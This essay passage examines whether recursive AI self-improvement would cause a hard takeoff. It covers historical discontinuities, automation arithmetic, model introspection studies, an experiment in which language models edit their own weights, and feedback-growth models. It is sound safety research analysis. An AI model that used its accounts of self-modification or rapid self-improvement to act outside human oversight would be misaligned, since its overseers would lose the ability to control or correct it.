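AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) covers 38 trends in 21 areas, from the size of ships to the strength of chess programs.

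| | Trends with at least one (of 38) | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| Jumps of more than 10 years | 20 | 88 |
| Jumps of more than 100 years | 15 | 39 |
| Robust jumps of more than 100 years | 12 | 14 |

Ten events account for the fourteen jumps in the bottom row. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes them all: the Pyramid of Djoser, the giant steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun of the First World War, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental missile, and a material that superconducts at unusually high temperatures.

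Some of these jumps had little to do with what was technically possible. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because its designer liked the idea, and it lost money for years. The Germans built the Paris Gun to frighten Parisians, which may be why it fired so much farther and higher than earlier guns but was inaccurate and used small shells.

Over the thousand years or so before nuclear weapons, explosives went from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful. This jump had several causes at once. The weapons used newly discovered physics, they needed a critical mass of material to work at all, and the project that built them cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars.

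The Atlantic flight shows how steady progress can produce a jump. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aircraft could fly at about the speed of the record-holding liner of 1909, but only for a few hundred feet. Aircraft got faster every year without affecting the record for crossing the ocean. When their range reached about 1,600 miles in 1919, they could make the crossing at roughly four times the speed of the fastest liner. The jump Yudkowsky forecasts would happen in much the same way if AI systems became steadily better at research but at first couldn't finish a project without people. The missile record followed the same pattern, and Grace notes that anyone tracking rocket speeds could have predicted that jump.

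In these counts, large, robust jumps occurred at about 0.1% per trend per year, or roughly a 3% chance over thirty years. That is probably too high for an ordinary technology, because AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions and chose trends that it thought might contain jumps (AI Impacts, 2019). Even important technologies don't always cause jumps. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* points out that penicillin and the Haber process, which turns nitrogen from the air into fertiliser, weren't discontinuities on a narrow definition. Neither of the study's two AI trends, in chess and image recognition, had a jump of even ten years' progress.

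But even the ten-year threshold is too strict for AI. Yudkowsky's claim is also closer to a change in the rate of progress than to a jump in level. In 15 of the 38 trends, progress sped up or slowed down sharply at least once, and in 14 of those 15, at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace presents this as a quick observation that someone should check.

How large a jump looks also depends on the trend it is compared with. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of warships. But warships had been growing faster than exponentially, along a hyperbola, a curve that rises toward infinity as it approaches a definite date. The ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve. Research that speeds itself up could follow a similar curve, and then one analyst would see a huge jump where another saw the trend continuing.

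None of the 38 technologies did research on its own successors, so the study can't show how often that kind of feedback produces a jump. The study still gives a reason to doubt a jump in AI unless there is a specific cause, which Yudkowsky thinks he has identified.

### How gradual automation can end steeply

Christiano could be right that abilities arrive in stages and still be wrong that research speed rises smoothly. Suppose that AI systems take over a share s of research work and do it k times as fast as people did (this k is a speed, unlike the k of the reactor). People do the rest at their old pace. A project that used to take a year now takes 1 − s of a year for the human part and s/k for the AI part, so the whole goes faster by a factor of

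1 / (1 − s + s/k).

| Share of the work done by AI | Speed-up if AI is 100 times as fast | Speed-up if AI is 10,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 9 | 10 |
| 99% | 50 | 99 |
| 100% | 100 | 10,000 |

The work that humans still do limits the speed of research. If humans do half of it, even an infinitely fast AI could only double the pace. If AI does 90% of the work, making it a hundred times faster might raise the pace of research from 9 times the original to 10. Once AI does all of the work, the same improvement makes research a hundred times faster. A laboratory's AI systems could therefore become enormously better at most research work while its research speed hardly changed.

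Automating the last few percent of the work speeds up research far more than automating the first few percent. If the AI is a hundred times as fast as people, going from 99% to 100% automated doubles research speed, and so does going from zero to about 50%. If AI took over one percentage point of the work each month, research would take four years to double its speed. In the last ten months, it would go from 9 to 100 times the original speed, with half of that final speed arriving in the last month.

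The rise in research speed is steeper still if faster research also speeds up the automation. Suppose that automating each percentage point of the work takes a month at the original human pace, and proportionally less as the pace rises. The first half of the work then takes about 38 months to automate, and the next 40 points take about a year. The last tenth takes 18 days, during which research speed rises from 9 times the original to 100 times. Research speed never jumps in this example, and mediocre self-improvement comes first and lasts for years, as Christiano said. But somebody watching research speed would still see something very like a hard takeoff at the end.

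The 18-day figure depends on generous assumptions. The last tasks are probably last because they are hard, and if they take ten times as much research as the others, the 18 days become six months. If automating them requires a new model, it can't happen faster than someone can train one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* finds that growth can go to infinity at a definite date only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. The formula also assumes that people keep the same mixture of tasks, but researchers who can have code written in minutes will try approaches that need a lot of code and avoid those that need a lot of human attention. That speeds up research in the middle years and makes the final rise less steep.

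Tom Davidson, who has modelled takeoff in detail, predicts that it will be gradual but fast. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, he expects about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. He expects significantly superhuman AI within another year after that.

In the 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky asked what would happen if AI sped up every part of research except the journal editors. Christiano replied that he meant the speed of the whole system, including its actual bottlenecks, and accepted that he would have been wrong if a human gatekeeper ever became the main bottleneck. If editors accounted for 5% of the time, research could go at most twenty times as fast. But a company that wants a better AI doesn't have to publish in a journal. Some bottlenecks exist only because of custom or policy, and a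 manager can remove them quickly. Christiano conceded that a hard takeoff was very likely if people refused to use capable AI for AI research and then one day became willing.

### Is AI theory one skill or many?

Suppose AI does 90% of the work and research runs at nine times its old speed. If a single skill covers the remaining tenth, research jumps to 100 times its old speed when AI systems acquire that skill. If the remaining tenth needs ten separate skills that arrive a year apart, research reaches only 17 times its old speed after five years, 50 times after nine, and 100 times after ten. The rise is then spread over a decade, although the last skill still doubles the speed.

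Yudkowsky's 2008 claim depends on AI theory being like the single skill. He still thought along those lines in 2021, when he spoke of an AI that would be the first to master "the real core of generality". He compared that moment to an AI system that doesn't work at all until its designer is told about one missing technique. Christiano agreed that this happens to individual projects all the time, but he didn't expect it at the leading edge, where researchers have already used the easy techniques. He predicted that coding assistants would start out poor and improve a little at a time.

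The work looks more like many skills. Hyperdimensional describes it as finding efficiencies in complicated software, designing and testing experiments for training models, and building the interfaces through which people use them. It predicts that this work won't be automated in one recognisable event. *The low hanging fruit of AI self improvement* models self-improvement as a series of overlapping S-shaped curves, one for each category of work. In each category, weak AI systems contribute little, better ones produce more improvement than it took to make them, and eventually further gains become hard to find. The total rises steadily if the categories overlap heavily, and sharply only if many of them start improving quickly at nearly the same level of ability.

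An AI could also master the theory of AI one piece at a time. Researchers already have scaling laws, which are formulas that predict how a model's performance improves with more computing power and data, but they can't use these formulas to work out which tasks to reward a model for in training. An AI's theory could also be only partly right, and it would be better than no theory even if only one in fifty of the changes based on it succeeded.

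Even so, theory reduces the number of experiments needed, unlike other research skills. Faster coding doesn't make a test on a computer cluster finish sooner, but a theory for choosing better ideas makes most of the tests unnecessary. Suppose experiments take up half of all research time, and AI can't speed them up but does everything else a hundred times as fast as people. The table shows how research speed depends on how often an idea works.

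| Ideas that work | Time spent on experiments, relative to the start | Research speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100% | 2 |
| 1 in 50 | 50% | 4 |
| 1 in 20 | 20% | 10 |
| 1 in 5 | 5% | 33 |

So an AI that learned AI theory could raise research speed from 2 to 33 in a laboratory where machines already did every other task. That is the best case for singling out theory, as Yudkowsky did. But the laboratory would pass through 4 and 10 on the way unless the understanding came all at once. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that self-improvement is real but doesn't lead to a fast takeoff. That seems the better guess for theory in particular, because people and AI systems have so far acquired it a piece at a time.

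## What is there for a neural network to understand about itself?

A seed AI would learn how it thinks by reading its own program. In 2008, a reader raised a problem with this in a comment on Yudkowsky's prediction of a discontinuity. The reader suspected that a real AI's working code would be fairly small and already optimised by people, and that the mind itself would be a vast collection of numbers and connections that some learning process had produced from the code. An AI could improve the code for a limited gain, but it might understand the numbers no better than neuroscientists understand a whole brain, even though they nearly understand a single neuron.

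The code that defines a neural network today can fit into a few hundred lines, and an engineer can read it in an afternoon. The software that spreads training over thousands of chips is much longer, but people wrote that too. Nobody wrote the weights, and a fairly small modern model has 27 billion of them. Looking at one every second, without sleeping, would take about 855 years. Yang, Salzmann and Süsstrunk (2025), in *Weight Space Representation Learning with Neural Fields*, note that researchers have traditionally viewed weights as "opaque byproducts of optimization".

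Another reader thought the objection made little difference, because if an AI can write a better AI, it doesn't matter whether the new one counts as "itself". The reader added that the AI might find it harder to give the same goals to a successor built from scratch. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, similarly argued in *Self-improvement without self-modification* (2015) that an AI that isn't allowed to alter its own code can still build another agent and hand over its resources to it, or improve the tools and processes around itself.

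Nate Soares, who worked with Yudkowsky, explained in *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* (2022) why they had stressed the idea so much. Many people used to doubt that AI would go far beyond human ability. Recursive self-improvement gave them a reason to expect that it would, since a machine that can do whatever its builders do can carry on their work. Soares didn't think a rapid rise in AI ability depended on recursive self-improvement.

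But the 2008 prediction still needs an AI that understands something about networks like itself which human researchers don't.

### The recipe, the scaffold and the weights

An AI system could study three parts of its own design, and developers understand some of them much better than others.

The training recipe consists of the network's layout, the training program, and the choice of data and tasks. Engineers know every line of the code and can use scaling laws to predict the effect of more compute, but they are much worse at predicting whether a new idea will help. They usually have to train one small network with the change and another without it, which can take hours or days, and the result doesn't always hold at a larger scale. An AI with real insight into training could skip most of these trials. It would still have to wait for the final training run, unless its insight also greatly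 reduced the compute needed for training.

Developers understand the scaffold as well as any other program, but it is harder to predict how the model will respond to it. A reworded instruction or a new way of storing notes may help or hurt, and developers have to run the system on many tasks to find out. These trials are much quicker than training a leading model. Huxiu's Chinese survey of the field, *递归自我改进* ("Recursive Self-Improvement", 2026), reports that a program called AIDE² found seven successive improvements to its own scaffold in eight days. An AI that understood how the model responds to scaffolds could find such improvements with fewer trials, but a scaffold can only bring out abilities that the weights already support.

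Researchers can read and overwrite any weight, but it is hard to know what to write. They usually change weights by training the model a little more. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* describes a more direct method. Researchers run two short rounds of extra training, one to produce a behaviour and one to produce its opposite, and subtract one set of weight changes from the other. They can then add the resulting direction to the model's weights or remove it. They used this method to reduce sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear. The method doesn't require knowing what any individual weight does.

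| | Who or what produced it | When a change takes effect | What insight would save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training recipe | Engineers, with help from AI | After a new training run | Most of the trial runs |
| Scaffold | Engineers, with help from AI | The next time the system starts | Many of the trials on tasks |
| Weights | The training program | At once, if someone edits them directly | The training run itself |

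Developers already have complete access to all of this, so to add anything, an AI would have to bring a better theory, more research labour or faster work. Thousands of copies of an AI could examine a network for months without getting tired, and each copy might work faster than a person. But extra labour and speed don't depend on self-understanding, since the same copies could study another company's model just as well.

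Yudkowsky's argument depends on theory, and a theory would make the most difference if it explained the weights. If an AI understood the weights well enough to rewrite them directly, some improvements would take hours instead of months. An AI might also have an advantage over human researchers in understanding them, if it could observe its own workings from the inside.

### Can a model observe its own workings?

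When a network processes a text, each layer passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. The activations depend on the text and hold the intermediate results of the network's computation, while the weights stay the same for every text.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of whether a model can report on its activations. The researchers subtracted a model's activations on a comparison text from its activations on a text in capital letters, and took the difference as the model's representation of "all caps". They then told the model that someone might inject a "thought" into its activations, added the difference on only some trials, and asked what it noticed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes detected the injection and named the concept correctly. In the researchers' example, it reported an injection before it had written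 anything that could have revealed the concept, so it must have drawn on its activations. Some other models succeeded less often.

These tests give the model a lot of help. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the researchers tell the model that they can inject thoughts and ask on every trial whether it detects one. Even when asked directly, a model can answer wrongly while its activations hold the right information. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues injected concepts into the earlier context of a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. By default, the model denied almost all the injections, reporting only 0.3% of them. But its intermediate layers showed clear signs of detection, which faded in the last few layers. When the researchers gave the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, it reported 39.9% of the injections, and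 false alarms rose by only 0.6%.

The model was worse at identifying the concept. Telling nine equally likely concepts apart without error takes about 3.17 bits of information. The model's answers carried 0.61 bits without the document. They carried 1.05 bits with it, about a third of the total needed.

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues estimated how much of its own activity a model can report. Their study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, uses a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each word in a model's vocabulary, the lens finds the pattern of activations that makes the model more likely to say that word, now or later, on average over a thousand texts. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model answered "Soccer". When they replaced that pattern with the one for "Rugby",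 the model answered "Rugby".

They then split the model's representation of each concept into a part that the lens can express and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6–7% of the variation, yet nearly all of the model's ability to report the concept depended on it. When they swapped that part for another concept's, the new concept appeared among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

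Another of their tests shows how a model can use knowledge without having it available to report. The researchers gave the model a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, the model supplied an adjective, but the word "adjective" didn't appear in the lens. When they asked which part of speech came next, "adjective" appeared in the lens while the model was still reading the passage.

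The true reportable share could be larger, because the basic lens covers only concepts that the model writes as a single token (a word or a piece of a word). But even full access to its activations wouldn't give a model a theory of its design. People can report that they are thinking about rugby without knowing anything about neurons, and thousands of years of human introspection haven't produced a plan for a better brain. The models in these experiments report what they are representing at a given moment, but improving a network requires knowing how its weights produce those representations and what would happen if the weights were different.

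### A model that edited its own weights

An AI can also study a network from the outside, with the tools human researchers use. Researchers call it automated interpretability when an AI tries to explain what the parts of a network do.

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave models this job with their own weights as the subject. They used the versions of Qwen3.5, a family of open models, with 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion weights. These models lose many marks in mathematics because they reach a token limit before finishing an answer. The researchers gave each model its graded answers to practice problems and a programming session in which it could read and overwrite its weights. It could also run its own network up to twenty times, to read its activations or to compare the edited version with the original on the same problems. The researchers blocked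 every kind of training, so each change had to come from code the model wrote.

In its first session, the 27-billion-parameter model examined an answer in which it had repeated the same four sentences until it reached the length limit. It found that its activations returned to almost the same state every 32 tokens, which the researchers' own analysis confirmed. It then found a direction in the activations that separated the looping answer from a finished one, and weakened that direction in ten blocks of weights. The edited version solved more of the ten looping problems the model had picked, but scored almost the same as the original on a broader set of thirty, so the model withdrew the edit. Although it had described the fault accurately, it couldn't predict which change would fix it.

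The model did better in a later session. Its first edits were to the late layers, where finished and unfinished answers differed most, and these mostly made it worse. It then tried an early layer, where the difference was small, and weakened one direction there by 5%. With this edit, accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3% on 490 problems the model had never seen.

The best-known result comes from eight further sessions, in which the researchers' software checked an edit on reserved problems before the model decided whether to submit it. Huxiu correctly reports a gain of 6.6 percentage points on unseen mathematics problems (the margin is about 1.5 points either way). Its claim of improvement over eight consecutive rounds is misleading, although the paper's abstract encourages that reading by stating that accuracy "only rises" over eight consecutive sessions.

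Every session started again from the original weights. In five of the eight, the model withdrew its edit or never found one worth keeping. The edits it submitted in sessions 1, 2 and 8 raised accuracy by 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 points over the original, though the first gain could easily be chance. The whole 6.6 points came from session 8. The sessions differed only in their random seeds, so the gains rose in order only by luck, as three different results do one time in six. Each submitted edit replaced the previous one, so the model in use would have become worse if the best session had come first.

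The edits also seem to have helped the model finish its answers within the limit much more than they improved its mathematics. The last column below is the number of correct answers divided by the number of answers that stayed within the limit.

| Version | Answers that reached the limit | Correct, of all answers | Correct, of finished answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 33.6% | 57.2% | about 86% |
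| After session 2's edit | 28.8% | 61.3% | about 86% |
| After session 8's edit | 26.1% | 63.8% | about 86% |

That is still a useful gain, because an unfinished answer is useless, but it removes a particular fault and doesn't add a new ability. The edit in session 8 was also very simple. It raised one setting by 0.5 in all 48 layers of a certain type, which, by the model's own account, made those layers forget faster and kept long reasoning from getting stuck. An engineer trying a few values for that setting might have found the same edit without any theory. In two other sessions, the model changed a related decay setting, raising it in one layer in one session and lowering it in nine layers in the other, and neither edit helped. This looks more like well-organised trial and error than a theory that predicts which changes will work.

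The strongest evidence for understanding is that a model repaired a damaged copy of itself. Fan and colleagues overwrote eight rows of one weight matrix with strong noise in a copy of the 27-billion-parameter model, and the copy then solved none of 200 test problems. They told the undamaged model only that some values were corrupt. It compared the largest weight in each matrix with a typical one, found a matrix where the ratio was 1,397 when no other exceeded about 162, and capped the extreme values. The repaired copy solved 33% of the problems, against 58.5% for the original. The repair also raised accuracy from 7.3% to 70.2% on tests with images, which the model hadn't seen during the session.

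Even here the diagnosis was only partly right. The model treated the damage as widespread and capped values in 19 healthy matrices as well as the damaged one. When the researchers applied only its change to the damaged matrix, the copy solved 55% of the problems. The fault was also planted, with a single cause and a known solution, so finding it was much easier than finding out why a healthy network isn't more intelligent.

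The smaller models did badly. The 2-billion model never edited anything, and at one point described itself as having no weights. The 4-billion model's edits broke it in all 17 tests, and it withdrew them at the end. The 9-billion model submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale, which may be true, but they analysed only one complete self-editing session for each of the smaller models. All three were also limited to 16,384 tokens per answer, which makes tests slow. The 27-billion model found nothing worth keeping in its session at that limit either.

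The experiment shows that a model can make itself measurably more accurate within a few hours, on a single processor and without training. This kind of improvement produces a new version far faster than a training run would, so part of Yudkowsky's picture looks more realistic than it did in 2008. The model could also experiment on copies of itself, which Yudkowsky had pointed out that people can't do.

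But the researchers never let an edited model run the next session, so the study doesn't show that an improved model is any better at improving itself. It's unclear whether finishing more mathematics answers would help it write better edits. There is also no sign that the model benefited from working on itself rather than on another model. The researchers describe a recent blog post by Takehi and colleagues in which a leading model fixed a similar looping fault in a much smaller model, again by editing weights without training. Fan and colleagues' model also relied on test results and measurements of its activations, which human researchers can collect just as well.

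Faster experiments seem to have mattered more than self-knowledge. In its first session, with answers of up to 16,384 tokens, the 27-billion-parameter model had time for only 7 of its 20 runs and based its edit on a single pair of answers. When the researchers cut the limit to 4,096 tokens, it used all 20 runs, compared 40 answers, and found the edit that it kept. Two sessions are too few to be sure, but the model had the same access to its weights in both, and the main difference was how many experiments it could fit into a few hours.

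## When does the feedback grow, and when does it fade?

When an AI improves itself, it can do more research, but the remaining improvements are harder to find. The feedback grows if the extra research outweighs the extra difficulty, and fades if it doesn't. Most recent models of this balance start from a 1995 equation by the economist Charles Jones, in which an economy needs more and more researchers to keep growing at the same rate.

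### The growth equation

Call the efficiency of AI software A, so that doubling A lets the same computers do twice as much. Call the amount of research labour L. In Jones's equation, efficiency rises at the rate

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β).

The factor δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.5, a laboratory needs four times as many researchers to get twice the results. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as the software improves. If β is zero, a team of constant size improves the software by the same percentage every year. If β is 0.5, the team's yearly percentage gain halves each time the software's efficiency quadruples.

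With a constant human staff, any β above zero makes progress slow down. But if AI does all the research, better software also enlarges the workforce. A laboratory that doubles the efficiency of its AI can run twice as many AI researchers on the same computers, so L = C·A, where C is compute. The equation becomes

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β).

Dividing by A gives the growth rate, δ C^λ A^(λ−β). If compute stays fixed, the growth rate rises over time when λ is greater than β and falls when λ is less than β. If they are equal, efficiency grows exponentially.

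Papers on this subject use r in two ways. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, r is the exponent 1 + λ − β. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) uses r for the number of times software doubles when total research effort doubles, which corresponds to the ratio λ/β. Both pass 1 at the same point but differ everywhere else. For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, the exponent is 1.2 and the ratio is 1.5. From here on, r means the ratio.

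Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. If λ − β is 0.2, the second takes about 10.4 months, the third about 9.1, and all ten doublings take just under six years. If λ − β is −0.2, the second takes about 13.8 months and all ten take about 20 years. The table shows the software's efficiency as a multiple of its starting level.

| Time since the start | λ − β = 0.2 | λ − β = 0 | λ − β = −0.2 |
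|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 years | 4.5 | 4 | 3.7 |
| 4 years | 38 | 16 | 10 |
| 6 years | 1,800 | 64 | 24 |
| 7 years | 137,000 | 128 | 35 |

Efficiency in the left-hand column goes to infinity after about 93 months, but its early growth doesn't look like a jump. It grows 2-fold in the first year, then 2.2-fold, 2.6-fold and 3.3-fold in the next three. After two years it is only about 20% ahead of the column where growth fades, and nobody could measure a difference that small with much confidence. Eth and Davidson cite an estimate that the training efficiency of language models doubled every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. That range is much wider than the gap between the two columns' second doublings, which take 10.4 months in the left-hand column and 13.8 in the fading one.

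Progress can be fast even when the feedback fades. In an example from Eth and Davidson, r is 0.7, AI has just taken over all of the research, and the first doubling of software performance takes one month. Each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, but software still improves about thirtyfold in the first year.

### How long one loop takes

The equation assumes that every small gain takes effect at once. In practice, an AI's discovery helps with further research only after someone has built it into a working system. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, shows that this delay changes what kinds of growth are possible.

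Suppose that the nth trip round the loop takes a time T_n and adds an amount ΔA_n to the AI's ability. Ability can reach any finite level before some fixed date (a vertical asymptote on a graph) if, and only if, two conditions hold:

- The times T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + … add up to a finite total.
- The gains ΔA_1 + ΔA_2 + ΔA_3 + … add up to infinity.

If the times for each trip have no finite total, the AI completes only a finite number of trips before any given date. Each trip adds a finite amount, so its ability on that date is finite. If the times have a finite total, the AI completes infinitely many trips within that time, and its ability passes every level unless the gains also add up to a finite total.

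Halving the time on each trip, as in Yudkowsky's thought experiment about researchers who run on ever-faster computers, meets the first condition. Times of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on don't meet it, because their sum grows without limit, though very slowly. Very large gains can't make up for a loop that shortens too slowly, as two extreme cases from Ord show. In the first, the nth trip takes 1/n units of time and multiplies ability by 2 to the power of its current value. Ability grows absurdly fast, but there is no asymptote. In the second, the nth trip takes 1/n^1.01 units of time and adds only 1/n to ability, yet ability goes to infinity at a definite date.

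Suppose that the gains in the table's explosive column take effect only every six months, and that the speed of research in each six-month round depends on efficiency at the start of the round. Efficiency is then about 15 times the original after four years, instead of 38, and about 400 times after seven years, instead of 137,000. It stays finite past the date of the supposed asymptote but still grows faster than exponentially, reaching about 140,000 times the original after ten years. Ord regards growth like this, which keeps speeding up but has no asymptote, as the normal result of a strong feedback loop.

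A hard takeoff doesn't require infinite ability, so the theorem doesn't rule one out. But it does make the generation time very important, and generation times differ enormously between loops. In Ord's examples, a successor to today's chip-printing machines takes decades, a better training method takes months, and a better scaffold takes seconds.

A loop through training could speed itself up, because more efficient methods also shorten training. Suppose the first run takes three months and each later run takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many runs would fit into 30 months. But if no run can take less than a week, the runs stop getting shorter after about 25 runs, or 28 months, and from then on there are at most 52 a year. Eth and Davidson think that shorter runs could let progress keep accelerating despite the delay. Ord agrees that the times could fall by a large factor,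 but he expects each kind of loop to have a minimum time.

A scaffold loop is already very short, but it has less to improve. Suppose that an AI edits its scaffold once a day, that the first edit makes it 5% better, and that each later gain is a tenth smaller than the last. It would be about 60% better after a month and would hardly improve after that. A training loop that adds 50% every six months would be behind for most of the year, but it would more than double the AI's ability by the end and could keep going. Ord thinks it very unlikely that an AI could take off by repeatedly redesigning its scaffold while its weights stay the same. Direct edits to the weights, like those in Fan and colleagues' experiment, take hours and can affect more of the system, but nobody has yet shown that one edit can help the AI make the next.

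If each generation improves the AI by a fixed percentage and the generation time has a minimum, growth speeds up while the generations are getting shorter and then settles into a faster exponential. Even a constant speed-up could be dangerous. If AI made research ten times as fast and feedback added no further speed-up, each year would bring as much progress as humans would make in a decade.

### How large are the returns?

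Eth and Davidson explain r with an imaginary laboratory where AI researchers write papers. Once they have written enough, the laboratory's computers can run twice as many AI researchers. The laboratory starts with one, which needs two months to write the two papers for the first doubling. If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 3 and then 4.5 months. If each needs only one and a half times as many, they take 2, 1.5 and then 1.1 months, and infinitely many fit into eight months. The doublings neither speed up nor slow down if each needs exactly twice as many papers as the last.

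Human research provides evidence about r because it shows how much extra effort each past doubling needed. Eth and Davidson collected estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which mostly measured effort by the number of researchers in a field.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
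| Data needed to train game-playing AI | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability (checking whether logical conditions can all be true) | 3.5 |

Four of the five estimates of r are above 1. But the range for image recognition, the field that Eth and Davidson consider most relevant, runs from 0.8 to 2.4, and the feedback fades if r is below 1. That estimate also measures the compute needed to train AI, while in the simple model the workforce grows when AI needs less compute to run. Laboratories also bought far more compute for experiments over these years while they hired more researchers, so some of the progress credited to the researchers may have come from the extra compute. If so, r would be lower in a laboratory whose compute stayed fixed.

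Davidson and Houlden turn this uncertainty into probabilities in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They chose ranges for the initial speed-up, the returns and the distance to the limits of software, then ran their model many times with values drawn from those ranges. They gave a 60% chance that progress would accelerate after AI took over the research, about a 60% chance that at least three years of progress would fit into one year, and about a 20% chance for ten years of progress. The ranges are judgements, and the percentages are no more reliable than they are. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill criticise this whole group of estimates for weak data and badly specified models, and recommend targeted experiments instead.

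In his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, the AI researcher François Chollet argued that science is already a self-improving system, because it improves its own tools and methods. Yet he judged its progress to be roughly linear, even though the number of scientists and their funding had grown exponentially. He expected a self-improving AI to be held back in the same way. He also argued that most human intelligence lies in culture and tools, so a better brain on its own would achieve little.

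There is good evidence for the first part of this argument. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that industries from farming to semiconductors have needed ever more research effort to keep growing steadily. But this shows only that β is above zero. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, progress slows with a constant human staff but speeds up with an AI workforce that grows with its own results. As Yudkowsky argued in 2008, scientists' discoveries have never directly produced more scientists or better brains, so the history of science doesn't show whether progress would speed up or slow down if they did.

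Whether progress looks linear also depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs' ratings have risen roughly linearly, but Ord points out that a rating is a logarithm of the odds of winning, so those odds have improved exponentially. Chollet's point about culture is weaker for AI than for an isolated genius, since an AI at a laboratory already has the laboratory's tools and much of humanity's written knowledge. His point about friction is harder to answer. In AI research, friction most likely comes from the compute needed for experiments.

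### Can more thinking replace experiments?

The simple equation lets AI labour grow without limit and leaves out experiments. If research needs a fixed ratio of thinking to testing, a million extra AI researchers will spend most of their time waiting for computers. But they might choose experiments more carefully, run small ones first and learn more from each result.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. When σ is zero, the two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions. When σ is below one, a shortage of either input limits the total, while above one, enough of either input can make up for a lack of the other. The table shows how research effort changes when labour grows and compute stays the same, if both inputs start out equally important.

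| σ | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with 10,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out how the condition for explosive growth depends on σ. If σ is above one, the only requirement is still that λ is greater than β. If σ is exactly one, the condition is stricter, because only part of the extra labour counts. If σ is below one, growth can explode only if β is negative, meaning that ideas become easier to find as software improves. They consider that fairly implausible, since even a constant staff of human researchers would then produce an explosion.

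Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to wages. A laboratory that can easily replace people with compute should respond by buying much more compute per employee, and these laboratories did. The estimate of σ was 2.58, which would allow an explosion on fixed compute if λ exceeds β.

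They then estimated σ another way, by counting how many experiments a laboratory can run at close to the full size of a leading model. This count is the relevant one if laboratories need experiments at that scale. Leading models have grown so much that each such experiment now takes far more compute than it used to, and its price has risen faster than wages. This method gave a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra AI researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

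So the same data imply that compute either hardly limits the feedback or stops it completely. The pessimistic version is supported by the fact that adding the size of training runs to the calculation changed the result drastically, which shouldn't have happened if the optimistic version were right. But the pessimistic version depends on worse data. Whitfill and Wu had one report that OpenAI's research compute was a third of its training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. This makes the number of full-size experiments constant by assumption, and they admit that it could make their estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The categories may not match exactly, but the ratio is clearly uncertain even for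 the one company and year with a report.

Eth and Davidson respond to the bottleneck by arguing that better algorithms let each experiment use less computing power, so fixed computers can run more of them. That works if researchers can keep learning from experiments on models of the same ability as before. If they always have to test at the scale of the newest model, a better algorithm makes both the experiment and the newest model more powerful, and the number of experiments stays the same. The dispute therefore depends on how well small experiments predict large ones. Whitfill and Wu include this in their model as a multiplier, so that if an experiment a thousandth of full size is good enough, a laboratory can run a thousand times as many. They assume that AI systems are no better at such predictions than people, and an AI with a real theory of training would break that assumption.

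Some improvements may also help only in larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms raise an AI's ability only up to a limit set by training compute. Past that limit, further discoveries would not help until the laboratory had more training compute. They consider it conclusively shown that algorithmic progress has favoured large models, but the evidence doesn't show that the limit is this strict.

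### Are today's loops strong enough?

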